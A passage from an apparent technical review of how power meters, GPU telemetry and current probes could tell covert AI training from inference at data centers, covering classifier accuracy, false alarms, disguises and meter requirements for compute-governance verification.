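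In the simulation by Wilkins and colleagues, power peaks in the afternoon and falls toward idle overnight, with a peak-to-average ratio of 1.19. This ratio covers a single day, so it isn't directly comparable with ratios that also include weekends and seasons. In both simulations, inference load rises and falls over the day, but both take their requests from Azure, so they are independent tests only of how servers turn requests into power, not of how users behave.

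Public request traces vary widely in scale. Vercellino and colleagues describe an Azure dataset with more than 44 million requests over nine days, or about 57 a second. BurstGPT, a dataset from a regional Azure OpenAI service, has more than 10 million requests over 213 days, or about one every two seconds. If users acted independently, the number of requests would typically vary by chance from one minute to the next by about 2 percent of the average in the larger dataset and about 20 percent in BurstGPT. Real requests come in bursts, so the actual variation is larger. A small deployment can therefore have an uneven load even if its users follow a regular daily schedule, and its daily cycle may be clear only after averaging over many days.

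A daily cycle does not prove that a site is running inference. Vercellino and colleagues also simulated a 10-megawatt site that ran thousands of separate training and fine-tuning jobs a day, with submission times based on logs from the Shanghai AI Lab. Researchers submit more jobs during the working day, so the site's power use followed a daily cycle, with peaks after 4 p.m. and slightly higher peak-to-average ratios than at their simulated inference site. Each job used at most 16 servers. The power use of a single training run that occupies a whole site for months would not rise and fall with office hours.

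### A day at DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually detailed account of one day of serving its V3 and R1 models, from noon on February 27 to noon on February 28, 2025, Beijing time. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the account, and *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025) gives the same figures. The service used 278 servers at its peak and 226.75 on average. Each server had eight Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, for a total of 2,224 GPUs at the peak and 1,814 on average. DeepSeek put the day's cost at $87,072, at $2 per GPU-hour, which is exactly the cost of running 1,814 GPUs for 24 hours.

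Over the 24 hours, the models received 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens. The system loaded saved results for 342 billion of the input tokens from a KV cache on disk, which left 266 billion for prefill. Output averaged about 1.9 million tokens a second across the service. DeepSeek reports an average output speed of 20 to 22 tokens a second, presumably for each answer, so roughly 90,000 answers must have been in progress at any moment. With that many answers starting and ending at unrelated times, any rhythm in total power use would have to come from something other than individual requests.

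DeepSeek used all of its servers for inference when load was high during the day, then moved some of them to research and training at night. The peak number of servers used for inference was 1.23 times the average. The power of a site can therefore stay level at night while fewer servers run inference. If the reassigned servers trained at close to full power, the site could draw more at night than during the day, and an observer with only hourly totals could mistake it for a site with a constant training load. A faster meter might detect a step cycle that appeared every night and disappeared in the morning.

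If the 278 servers were the whole pool, an average of about 51 were free for other work, or 9,840 GPU-hours a day. The approval threshold in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, 10<sup>22</sup> operations, corresponds to about 2,700 GPU-hours on H100s. If H800s do about as much arithmetic as H100s, one day's free time could provide more than three times that amount. Reaching the draft's prohibited level of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would take about four weeks at this rate. DeepSeek doesn't say how it divided the free machines between research and training, so 9,840 GPU-hours a day is an upper limit on the training done in that time.

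### Why a site's cycle can differ from its users'

Even at a site that runs only inference, power changes by a smaller percentage than demand, because idle servers still draw power. In the NLR model, if demand falls by two-thirds, from 90 percent of the servers to 30 percent, the site's power falls by only about 56 percent.

The way the operator distributes requests can matter even more, because the same change in demand could produce a large daily cycle at one site and almost none at another. The NLR model fills some servers to a chosen limit and leaves the others idle, so power falls when demand does. For coding prompts the limit is 100 a second, but a server already draws nearly its full power at 25. If the operator instead spread the requests evenly across all the servers, and demand fell overnight from 90 prompts a second on each server to 30, power would hardly change by the laboratory's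 measurements.

Operators can save electricity by giving up some of this spare capacity when demand is low. *DynamoLLM* (2024) proposes a system that automatically reconfigures an inference cluster as its load changes, and estimates that the system uses 52 percent less energy on average while keeping response times within their targets. A site that adopted such a system would probably draw less power overall and show a deeper dip at night, because the savings are likely to be largest when the most capacity is unused.

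Routing requests between regions can flatten a site's daily cycle or move it to another site. For example, two sites on opposite sides of the world might each have local demand that varies smoothly between 40 and 100 servers' worth of work. If each serves its own region, both have a strong daily cycle, 12 hours apart. If the operator pools the requests and divides them equally, each site handles 70 servers' worth all day. The operator could also keep one site at 100 around the clock and the other at 40. If the regions were closer together, total demand would still vary, but the operator could run one site at a constant level and let the other absorb all the variation.

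Sending a request to another continent adds a delay, and the new site may not have the KV cache from earlier in the conversation. At DeepSeek, 56 percent of input tokens came from the cache, so moving a conversation could mean processing much of it again. An operator may therefore prefer to keep users at a nearby site while it has room and send only the overflow to other regions. This would lower the daily peak at the busy site but leave the overnight trough.

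## Can sensors at the chip tell training from inference?

Sensors at the chip can usually tell training from inference in the laboratory, often from a few seconds of readings. Three studies from 2026 tested such sensors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari, used the readings that the chip itself reports. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the chip's supply cable. Kimpson used the same kind of probe, but to check whether the chip was doing only the work its operator had declared. The studies covered one to eight chips at a time. At a site with thousands of chips, even a low false-alarm rate produces many alarms. An operator who controls the software may also be able to change the readings.

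### The chip's own counters

Nvidia's GPUs constantly measure their own condition, and software can read the results through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML). Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these readings once a second: power, temperature, chip utilization, memory utilization, memory in use, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data entered and left the chip. Collecting them does not measurably slow the chip, whereas a detailed profiler can make a program take more than ten times as long. The readings contain none of the model's weights or training data, so an operator has less reason to object to sharing them.

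The researchers made 1,404 recordings on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Training accounted for 867 recordings and inference for 352. The other 185 covered idle chips and work such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training recordings, they disguised the training as something else.

To classify a recording, the researchers cut it into windows of 5 to 60 seconds and calculated 166 statistics for each window, such as its average power, how much the power varied, and how closely the power matched its own value a few seconds earlier. They gave these statistics to a random forest of 400 decision trees, each of which puts a window through a series of yes-or-no tests and votes for a label. They built the trees from examples whose labels they already knew. One reading a second is too slow to follow a training cycle of about 1 Hz,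 so the forest has to rely on slower changes and on combinations of counters.

The forest labeled 98.2 percent of 30-second windows correctly. It recognized 98.9 percent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. It was almost as accurate with 5-second windows. These figures cover nearly all the recordings, including the disguised ones. However, the researchers ran many programs more than once, so the forest could learn from one run of a program and be tested on another. In a stricter test on undisguised work, they left out one program at a time, and accuracy averaged 97.6 percent. When they left out one GPU model at a time, accuracy stayed above 99 percent on all nine, although the forest had already learned from many of the same programs on the other eight.

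Results for disguised training were less consistent. The researchers tested each of 20 families of disguise on a forest that had not seen it. On average, the forest detected 92.2 percent of the disguised training. The detection rate was above 90 percent for 15 families, but only 42.6 percent for the worst. After the researchers added examples of a disguise to the forest's training data, the forest detected it every time, but a verifier cannot be sure that the examples cover every disguise.

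The collection also includes no server that answers many users at once, which is how a large chatbot service works and where a verifier would most need data. The 98.2 percent figure therefore doesn't show how well the classifier handles continuous batching.

### From one chip to a thousand

Suppose a site has 1,000 GPUs that run only inference. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06 percent, the classifier would wrongly flag about 31 of them as training in every 30-second window, or about 88,000 false flags a day. The real number could be higher or lower, because the 3.06 percent is an average over everything that wasn't training, including idle chips and video rendering.

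Now suppose 10 of the 1,000 GPUs are training. The classifier would correctly flag about 10 chips in each window and wrongly flag about 30, so only one flag in four would be right. In general, if *p* is the share of windows that are training, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

In the researchers' test, 97.4 percent of flags were correct, which by this formula means that training made up about 54 percent of their windows. If training made up 1 percent of windows, 25 percent of the same classifier's flags would be correct, and at 0.1 percent, only 3 percent would be. The classifier would be no worse, but far more windows could produce a false alarm than a correct flag.

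A verifier could wait for several flags in a row. If errors were independent, three consecutive windows from the same chip would all be wrong about 3 times in 100,000, and 1,000 GPUs would produce roughly one false alarm an hour. But errors are unlikely to be independent. An average error rate of 3 percent could come from a few kinds of work that the classifier gets wrong every time, and then waiting would not help. If a site ran the same model on all 1,000 GPUs, the number of false flags might be close to zero or close to 1,000, depending on the model. Kimpson later found this kind of consistent error in a different classifier, which labeled every window of ordinary prompt processing as training.

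The forest also gives a confidence score, so the verifier can require a higher score before acting. Raising the required score reduces false alarms but misses more training. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for covert training would accept more false alarms, while a cloud company would prefer fewer, to avoid bothering legitimate customers.

### Does training's extra energy give it away?

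Rahman and Tajdari argue that no disguise can stop training from using three times as much energy per token as inference. An operator can only move the energy use around or do less training. But a verifier with only a power reading can't calculate the energy per token, because it doesn't know how many tokens the chip processed.

Published speeds for the largest version of Llama 3.1 show how much this matters. Scher and Thiergart used these speeds for a different calculation. In training, a group of 128 H100s processed about 131,000 tokens every 6.2 seconds. In inference, 16 GPUs could read about 5,000 prompt tokens a second or produce about 1,000 new ones. The table converts these speeds into energy per token, assuming a chip draws its full 700 watts in training and prefill and half that in decode.

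| Work | Tokens per second per GPU | Assumed power (watts) | Energy per token (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 165 | 700 | 4.2 |
| Prefill | 312 | 700 | 2.2 |
| Decode | 62 | 350 | 5.6 |

By this estimate, training takes about twice as much energy per token as prefill, and less than decode. The comparison is rough, since the speed per chip depends on how many chips work together, and the groups here were of different sizes. But it shows why the ratio of three doesn't apply to metered energy. The ratio assumes that the chip does arithmetic equally efficiently in training and inference, which is not true of decode. A chip that used 0.7 kilowatt-hours in an hour could have either trained on about 600,000 tokens or read about 1.1 million tokens of prompts.

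The paper's own classifier does not depend on the argument either. For real monitoring, Rahman and Tajdari recommend two forest classifiers, one to separate AI work from everything else and one to separate training from inference. The second ignores absolute power levels so that it doesn't memorize the levels of particular chips and models. They also measured the arithmetic intensity (the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it moves from memory) of 286 non-training workloads on an H100. Of these, 101 (more than a third) fell within the range typical of training. The researchers conclude that a verifier has to look at how the readings change over time.

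The energy argument is more useful for showing what an operator gives up by training in secret. Energy used for hidden training can't be used to serve users, so the site will either draw more power or serve fewer tokens than it should. To notice the difference, the verifier needs a token count it can trust. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates bounds on hidden computation, but it has to assume that nobody can forge the meter's readings and that the declared work really ran.

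### A probe on the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a measurement that the operator does not control, the current in the chip's supply cable. They ran 17 openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, on a single H200 and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. For each model they made ten recordings of inference and ten of each of three kinds of training. Recordings of 25 non-AI programs brought the total to 930.

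They also used two random forests in sequence, first to separate AI work from other work and then to separate training from inference. The forests used 30 statistics, none of which depended on the size of the current. Most described how the variation in current was spread across frequencies. The method labeled 97 percent of the recordings correctly, compared with 55 percent for always guessing training. The test recordings came from AI models that were not in the forests' training data, but those models may have belonged to the same families as models that were. For example, the collection included three sizes of Qwen3, so the forests could have been trained on one size and tested on another.

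Training stood out most clearly when the chip updated the model's weights. An update moves a lot of data through memory but needs little arithmetic, so the current briefly becomes quieter and varies mostly at low frequencies. Inference doesn't update weights, so it lacks this sign. The sign doesn't depend on the pause for exchanging gradients, so a probe can detect training even on a single chip. Filler computation might hide it, but neither probe study tested that.

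For each model, the training and inference recordings used the same batch size and text length, so the forests couldn't separate them by job size alone. But two things made the comparison easy. The inference job processed prompts in a repeated loop, with no decode, no gaps between requests, and no changes in demand. Every training recording also contained at least one complete weight update. On a very large run, where a step may take tens of seconds, a five-second recording could miss the update entirely.

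When the researchers reduced the sampling rate from about 10 million readings a second to 38,000, accuracy fell only to about 95 percent. Slower sensors would be cheaper, and operators may also accept them more readily. Other researchers have used physical measurements of this kind to work out the structure and weights of neural networks, and to reconstruct users' text. An agreement could specify a sensor that is too slow to do this, although Gargiulo and Kulp did not test how much a slower sensor would still reveal.

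They made another 680 recordings of training under four kinds of disguise, and tested a classifier on each kind after it had been trained on the other three. For three of the kinds, it detected at least 99 percent of the recordings. For the fourth, they put the detection rate between 48 and 88 percent. Adding a test for the brief dip of a weight update raised this to at least 98 percent. They calibrated the test to cause no false alarms on the original recordings, but it did cause some on recordings left out of the calibration.

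The disguises also cut training speed by 28 to 69 percent on the four models for which the paper gives figures, so a run would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Scher and Thiergart had guessed that changing a chip's utilization enough to mislead a classifier might add about 20 percent to the cost of training, and judged that a government could afford it. The measured slowdowns suggest a larger increase, but a government determined to hide a run might still accept the lower end of the range.

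Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that disguising training is much harder with the faster probe than with the chip's counters. Their results may support this, but the comparison is looser than it appears because the two studies used different disguises and models. They also report the telemetry study's average accuracy on unfamiliar disguises as 98.2 percent, but that average was 92.2 percent, and 98.2 percent was the study's overall accuracy.

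### Checking the chip against its declaration

Both of these classifiers learn what training looks like from labeled examples, so an operator can search for a disguise that the examples don't cover. Scher and Thiergart proposed recognizing permitted work instead. The operator would run its usual, permitted work while an inspector with temporary access to the code confirmed what was running and recorded the power and other readings. After that, the verifier would only check that the readings still matched. To hide training, the operator would have to make it look like one particular permitted job, which is harder than making it look unlike training.

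Computer security has older versions of this idea. *PowerAlert* (2017) learns the normal pattern of current into a computer's processor and looks for departures from it. It measures the current with a loop around the power line rather than using the processor's built-in readings. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a 2026 workshop paper, applied a related approach to telemetry from a single GPU.

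As far as Kimpson could find, he was the first to test the full proposal with an external sensor. He ran a small language model on one H200 and fitted an isolation forest to recordings of three permitted activities: decode, prefill and idling. An isolation forest is another collection of decision trees, but it needs no labels. Each tree splits the recorded windows at random until every window is separate from the rest. Unusual windows usually take fewer splits to separate. The forest therefore gives a new window a high score if it takes few splits, which means the window is unlike the permitted work.

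The verifier also has to decide how high a score should count as suspicious. Kimpson took a second set of recordings of permitted work and set the threshold so that 95 percent of those windows scored below it. The forest flagged at least 99.9 percent of the training windows, including those from all five groups of disguises he tried, even though he had shown it no examples of training. On recordings from a separate day, it wrongly flagged 0.6 percent of decode windows and 0.1 percent of idle ones.

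A verifier would probably watch a chip continuously, so Kimpson also tested the method as a monitor. It examined a new five-second window every second and raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. The test day contained 192 episodes of training hidden inside declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The recording cut four of them short, and the monitor caught the other 188. The median delay was 3.0 seconds for the 141 episodes that set off a new alarm. In the other 47, the alarm was already on when the training began. Kimpson counts these as detected because the monitor flagged few windows between episodes.

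There is much less evidence on false alarms. The monitor raised one in 8.8 hours of permitted work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and ran declared decode for less than half an hour. The alarm came while the chip was idle, and at that rate a site with 1,000 idle chips would have about 120 false alarms an hour. There were no false alarms during decode, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as 6.3 an hour for each chip, or 6,300 an hour for 1,000 chips. The test day included no declared prefill, so the false alarm rate for prefill is unknown.

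An alarm from this method shows only that the chip did something the operator hadn't declared, which may or may not have been training. Undeclared non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8 percent of the time, and its scores were no different from those for training. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which prompts inspectors to investigate but does not prove a violation. An operator that started serving a new model without a new recording could set off alarms for as long as the model ran. Scher and Thiergart expect inspectors to need access to the code again after every major change.

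On the same chip, an ordinary classifier did almost as well when Kimpson gave it examples of both training and permitted work. It caught every window in most groups of disguised training, but only 76 percent in its weakest run. The gap was larger for classifiers built from other people's recordings. Kimpson rebuilt two from Gargiulo and Kulp's published data, one with their disguised training and one without. The first caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also flagged 100 percent of ordinary prefill windows as training. The second flagged only 2.4 percent of prefill windows but missed one of the three runs completely. Some of this may be due to his equipment and settings, since his version reached only 91 percent accuracy even on the original recordings. But a verifier who brought a ready-made classifier to a new site could not have predicted either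 failure.

### When the reference recording is wrong

The reference recording takes the place of the labeled examples, so any mistake in it affects everything the monitor does afterwards. Kimpson tested several kinds of mistake. When he recorded only decode and not idling, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. This makes the monitor useless, but Kimpson calls it a loud failure because the verifier can at least see that something is wrong.

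The method uses one set of recordings to learn what permitted work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. Kimpson made a small change, leaving idling out of the first set but keeping it in the second. The forest then gave idling high scores because it was missing from the first set, and this raised the threshold from 0.63 to 0.79. Training scored below the new threshold, so the monitor missed all 188 training episodes. It also raised no alarms on the declared work, so from the outside it looked like a monitor that was working well.

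The same thing happens if the chip does some training while the verifier makes the recording. The threshold is at the 95th percentile, so once training makes up about 5 percent of the windows used to set it, the threshold falls among the scores for training. At that point, the monitor began to miss hidden training that it had caught before. When the other set of recordings contained training, the forest instead learned to treat training as normal.

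A verifier can look for silent failures by running some training and checking that the monitor flags it. This check would have exposed the case where idling had raised the threshold, since the monitor then flagged only 0.17 percent of ordinary training. But when a little training had entered the threshold recordings, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of ordinary training while missing a hidden run that looked more like inference. The test therefore has to resemble the training the verifier is worried about, so the verifier would again need examples of disguised training, though only to test the monitor, not to build it.

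The recordings also have to cover enough time. Kimpson's full set, recorded over several days, gave stable results for decode over five days. When he instead used about four minutes from a single run, the detector flagged 29 percent of decode windows from other days. Even with the full set, the lowest score in the hidden run that most resembled inference was 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629, and some ordinary decode windows scored higher than 0.658.

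These results come from one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, about 2,400 times smaller than the largest Llama 3.1. A commercial site may serve dozens of models under constantly changing load, and the reference would need to cover all of them. Each addition widens the range of readings that the monitor accepts as normal, which probably leaves more room for hidden work. Kimpson did not test this effect. He also did not test an operator that adjusts its disguise in response to the monitor, or the kind of disguise that caused the most trouble in both earlier studies. He measured the 99.9 percent detection rate on the same recordings he used to develop the method. Only the false-alarm rates and the monitoring results come from a separate day.

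### What each method has to trust

| Study | What makes the readings reliable | What the verifier compares them with | What a flag suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | The operator cannot alter the chip's reports | Labeled examples of training and other work | Training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | The probe stays in place and the operator cannot tamper with it | Labeled examples of training and other work | Training |
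| Kimpson | The probe stays in place and the operator cannot tamper with it | Recordings of declared work, made when no training was running | Undeclared work of some kind |

Telemetry is easiest to trust when the party reading it also runs the machines. A cloud company checking whether a customer is training a model controls the software underneath the customer's programs, so the customer can disguise the work but can't falsify the readings. If the data center's operator is the suspect, it can do both. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that someone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log that would reveal this. An operator could also replay old readings from a day of ordinary inference. A better classifier would not help, because the readings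 would be false.

Rahman and Tajdari accept this and list what a trustworthy system would need: a way to read the counters without interference from the operator, signatures that stop readings from being replaced or replayed on the way to the verifier, and protection for the monitoring software. Nvidia's confidential computing mode, which isolates a program and its data from the rest of the server, provides some of this. But Monfared and colleagues note that researchers have broken it at low cost, and that Nvidia does not claim it resists advanced physical attacks. They propose a method that doesn't use the counters. The verifier sends the GPU a computation of known difficulty and times the answer, which arrives late if the chip is busy with something else. This can reveal that a supposedly idle chip is working, but not what it is working on.

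An independent meter can also measure power use that the GPU's counters leave out. Rahman and Tajdari connected one desktop computer to a smart plug and compared its readings with the GPU's own. For ordinary work, the two rose and fell closely together, with the rest of the computer adding about 70 to 80 watts. With some of the disguises, the rest of the computer added 180 to 230 watts, which the GPU's counters did not include, because the disguise made the computer's main processor work hard. The plan for a follow-up project, *adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, listed on the funding site Manifund, is to use physical sensors because of the risk of false telemetry.

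A probe works even if the software is dishonest, but it needs physical security. Gargiulo and Kulp think a regulator would probably have to monitor the site continuously. The verifier must also know that the probe measures all of the chip's power. In Kimpson's setup, the chip drew some current through its slot in the server, where the probe could not measure it.

The verifier can trust the reference recording only if someone made sure that the chip was doing the declared work and nothing else at the time. Kimpson likens this to a problem in nuclear disarmament, where inspectors can compare a warhead with a reference item but first have to establish that the reference item is a real warhead. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could make the recordings on its own secure cluster of similar chips, so that the operator could not interfere with them. But the recordings would have to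 match the operator's chips closely enough to be useful, and someone could have tampered with the verifier's hardware before it arrived.

Both probe methods also assume that the verifier can attach a sensor to an individual chip. Kimpson and colleagues expect real agreements to rarely allow such close access, so they studied a power meter outside the computing hardware.

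## Can a meter for the whole facility tell them apart?

In simulations, five minutes of readings from a meter on a whole facility are usually enough to tell whether inference or a large training run is using most of the power. Kimpson and colleagues found this using a method borrowed from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. They have not tested it on power measurements from a real facility, and nobody else seems to have either.

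A facility meter is much easier to install than a probe on every chip. Baker and colleagues think a few standard electricity meters might be enough to measure a data center's total draw, whereas measuring each chip precisely might mean altering thousands of servers. But a facility meter combines the power use of everything in the data center, including processors, network equipment and cooling. It is also far too slow to record the brief change in current that marks a weight update on a single chip. The main remaining sign of training is the step cycle, a rise and fall in power about once a second.

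### The simulated site

Kimpson and colleagues generated 200 five-minute records of a site whose main job was inference, as its operator had declared, and another 200 in which a large training run had replaced the inference. In both cases the main job had 90 percent of the site's peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs had 1.25 percent each. Both kinds of site therefore did some training, and the detector had to find the large run.

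The training power follows Ko and Zhu's model, with an added drift that makes each large run's cadence wander around its starting value. A change typically lasts for about 50 steps. The researchers tried drifts with standard deviations from 0 to 1.5 Hz. The slowdowns of tens of percent in production clusters would change the cadence of a 1 Hz run by a few tenths of a hertz, so the largest drifts are much larger than an ordinary run is likely to have.

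Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so the researchers built their own simulation. The baseline is a constant half of the job's peak power. Random variation between 0.1 and 4 Hz represents decode, and its strength changes over several seconds as the mix of requests changes. Short pulses at random times, about one every 12 seconds, represent prefill. The simulated inference has no fixed rhythm, but they deliberately made it noisy. It varies more than the simulated training between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, where their detector searches, so a detector that measured only the amount of variation would mistake each for the other.

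### Following a line that moves

A steady cycle produces a spectral line at one frequency. If the cycle's frequency drifts during the recording, the line spreads over neighboring frequencies and its peak shrinks or disappears. Astronomers have the same problem with spinning neutron stars, which may emit gravitational waves at a frequency that wanders. *Hidden Markov model tracking of continuous gravitational waves from a neutron star* (2016) follows such a signal with the Viterbi algorithm, which efficiently finds the best path through a sequence of possibilities. Kimpson and colleagues apply the same algorithm to power use.

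Their tracker first cuts the record into 16-second frames. Each frame starts 8 seconds after the previous one, so a five-minute record gives 36 overlapping frames. It then calculates a spectrum for each frame, which gives the strength of the variation at each frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 of a hertz apart, so the search band contains 23 frequency bins.

The tracker then compares each bin with the median bin of the same frame. If *S*(*k*, *j*) is the strength in bin *k* of frame *j*, and *M*(*j*) is that frame's median, the contrast is

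*L*(*k*, *j*) = ln(*S*(*k*, *j*) / *M*(*j*))

A bin at the median has a contrast of 0, and a bin ten times as strong has a contrast of 2.3. The tracker compares each frame only with itself, so a gradual rise in the site's total load does not look like a line.

Finally, the tracker picks one bin in each frame to form a path. It looks for the path that collects the most contrast while moving as little as possible between frames. The score of the record is

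*V* = (1/*N*) × max [ Σ *L*(*k<sub>j</sub>*, *j*) − *λ* × Σ |*k<sub>j</sub>* − *k<sub>j−1</sub>*| ]

where *N* is the number of frames, *k<sub>j</sub>* is the bin that the path occupies in frame *j*, and "max" means the highest value over all possible paths. The first sum adds up the contrast along the path. The second counts how many bins the path moves in total, and *λ* is the penalty for each one, which the researchers set to 1.

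Suppose a line has a contrast of 3 in every frame. If it stays in one bin, the score is 3. If it moves to a neighboring bin 18 times during the record, the path loses 18 points over 36 frames, and the score is still 2.5. Noise also produces strong bins, but at unrelated frequencies from frame to frame, so a path through them all would lose most of the points it gained.

There are 23<sup>36</sup> possible paths, far too many to try one by one. The Viterbi algorithm avoids this by keeping only the best path to each of the 23 bins in a frame and extending those paths to the next frame.

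The researchers set the alarm threshold at about 0.91, the score that 1 percent of simulated inference records exceeded. In one example of inference, the best path scored 0.73.

### How often it works

The tracker detected every large training run with a drift of up to 0.4 Hz, 99 percent of runs with a drift of 0.8 Hz and 96 percent with a drift of 1.5 Hz. A simpler test that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98 percent of runs with no drift, but only 59 percent with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23 percent with a drift of 0.4 Hz. Another standard test works only if the cycle stays exactly regular for the whole five minutes. It never detected more than 3 percent of runs, even without drift, because random variation in step length made the cycle too irregular.

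A benchmark that used the average spectra of both kinds of simulated site measured how much the tracker could improve. The benchmark caught every run, and the tracker came within 4 percentage points of it without those spectra. That is a good result, because a real verifier would not have them either. Removing the small background jobs changed the tracker's detection rate by at most 2 percentage points.

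The false-alarm rate is less certain than the detection rate. In each comparison, the threshold wrongly flagged 2 of the 200 inference records. With so few false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.3 to 3.6 percent, even for a site that behaved exactly like the simulated one.

### How fast the meter must be

A meter needs more than two readings per cycle to record a frequency correctly. The simulated cadences go up to 1.5 Hz, which would require more than three readings a second, but two readings a second were enough in the simulations.

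The reason is aliasing, which makes a cycle that is too fast for the meter appear in the record at a lower frequency. At two readings a second, a 1.2 Hz cycle appears at 0.8 Hz. All cycles between 1 and 1.5 Hz still produce a line between 0.5 and 1 Hz, which is within the tracker's search range.

At one reading a second, the record contains nothing above 0.5 Hz, so the tracker can search only from 0.3 to 0.5 Hz. Cadences of 0.5 to 0.7 Hz and 1.3 to 1.5 Hz reappear in that range, while those in between reappear below 0.3 Hz, where the tracker doesn't search. About 40 percent of the simulated cadences should therefore remain visible, and the tracker caught 33 percent of the runs.

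Relying on aliasing has drawbacks. Many instruments filter out frequencies too high for them to record correctly. With a sharp filter of this kind, the meter would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search band. Without one, unrelated oscillations can appear in the band. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a review of 160 documents on data centers and other large computing loads, attributes the 14.7 Hz oscillation in Virginia to the facility's backup power units. A meter that took two instantaneous readings a second would show that oscillation at 0.7 Hz, where the tracker could mistake it for training.

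The averaging window matters as much as the sampling rate. If a meter averages over *τ* seconds, it records a smooth swing of frequency *f* at

|sin(π*fτ*) / (π*fτ*)|

of its true size. For a 0.9 Hz swing and a one-second window, π*fτ* is 2.83 and its sine is 0.309, so the meter records about 11 percent of the swing. A swing of 3 megawatts would look like one of 0.33 megawatts. With a half-second window, the meter would record about 70 percent, or 2.1 megawatts.

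A one-second average completely removes the swing at exactly 1 Hz. A half-second average does so at 2 Hz, safely above the search band. In the simulations, the tracker detected 94 percent of runs with a half-second window but only 32 percent with a one-second window, although the meter took 20 readings a second both times. The half-second window would also shrink the Virginia oscillation to about 4 percent of its size.

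Detection also depends on the equipment between the chips and the meter, which can filter out the cycle. When the researchers simulated a filter that removed at least 90 percent of the swing around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the detection rate fell to between 45 and 63 percent. A filter that removed half of the swing had almost no effect. A verifier would also need to check for filtering inside the meter, since PNNL (2026), a US national laboratory, warns that grid monitors can weaken the oscillations they record even when they report quickly.

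### If the operator tries to hide the run

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways to disguise the step cycle. Only extreme reshaping of the training schedule evaded the tracker, hiding training in up to 73 percent of five-minute records.

This disguise does not slow the chips down, but the model learns less from the same amount of computation. When the researchers trained a model with 30 million parameters on one A100, two versions of the disguise needed 93 and 267 percent more compute to reach the same result as ordinary training. The version that needed less compute also hid the training better, so an operator would have no reason to use the other. After the researchers tuned the settings for both disguised and ordinary training, the 93 percent figure fell to 81 percent.

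The penalty could be quite different for a model more than 10,000 times larger, such as the largest Llama 3.1. Even at the small scale, theory predicted a penalty of 163 percent for one version, but the actual penalty was 267 percent. Still, the simulations suggest that the step cycle is harder to hide than Scher and Thiergart expected. They had thought that an operator could disguise simultaneous power changes across many GPUs with little loss of performance.

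A verifier would also keep watching for longer than five minutes. A day contains 288 such records, so at a 1 percent false-alarm rate, a site that ran only inference would still cause about three alarms a day. The researchers therefore combine the evidence from successive records. They compare each score with those of 5,000 simulated inference records and let *p* be the share that scored at least as high. Then they multiply a running total by

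*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

A record in the top 1 percent multiplies the total by 5, and an average one multiplies it by about 0.7. The verifier raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. A record that ranks above all 5,000 comparison records multiplies the total by about 35, so two in a row are enough, and an undisguised training run could set off the alarm in ten minutes. If the site runs only inference and the errors in different records are independent, the chance that the total ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1 percent. A simulation of 2,000 days of inference produced three alarms.

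Within six hours, this test caught every run that used the higher-overhead version of the disguise. For the lower-overhead version, it caught 44 percent within an hour, 75 percent within six hours and 87 percent within a day. Watching longer would not help much with the rest, because for 25 of the 200 runs, the scores were so close to those of inference that the total did not tend to grow.

### Periodic work that is not training

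An alarm shows that something at the site has a persistent rhythm, and training is only one possible cause. To see whether more information would help, the researchers built three classifiers that used several features of the power record. All three separated ordinary simulated training from ordinary simulated inference perfectly. The researchers then tried them on five loads that were not training:

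- a program that runs complete training steps but discards each update
- a program that calculates gradients and never updates a model
- a non-AI program with a similar cycle
- a power controller that switches back and forth at 0.4 Hz
- inference with requests that arrive in regular bursts

Every classifier labeled at least 97 percent of each load's records as training. The researchers had deliberately given all five loads a training-like rhythm, so the test does not show how often a real site would cause such alarms. Better analysis of the same records may not remove them, because the program that discards its updates produces the same power record as real training, and any detector will give identical records the same label.

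Ordinary equipment can also make power use rise and fall rhythmically. On a real A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz that came from the card's power management and appeared whenever the load varied. They expect this to matter less at a large site, because the cards' controllers aren't synchronized and their cycles would largely cancel out.

Gravitational-wave observatories keep lists of frequencies that their own instruments produce and discard any signal found there. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that a verifier could make a similar list for each facility. The verifier would need access to the hardware to make it, and could no longer detect a training run whose cadence matched a listed frequency. Without a list, the day-long test could make the verifier more confident that it had found a training run when it had only detected other equipment. Random noise rarely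 pushes the test's running total to 1,000, but a cooling pump or controller with a steady cycle could push it up with every record.

### How realistic is the simulated inference?

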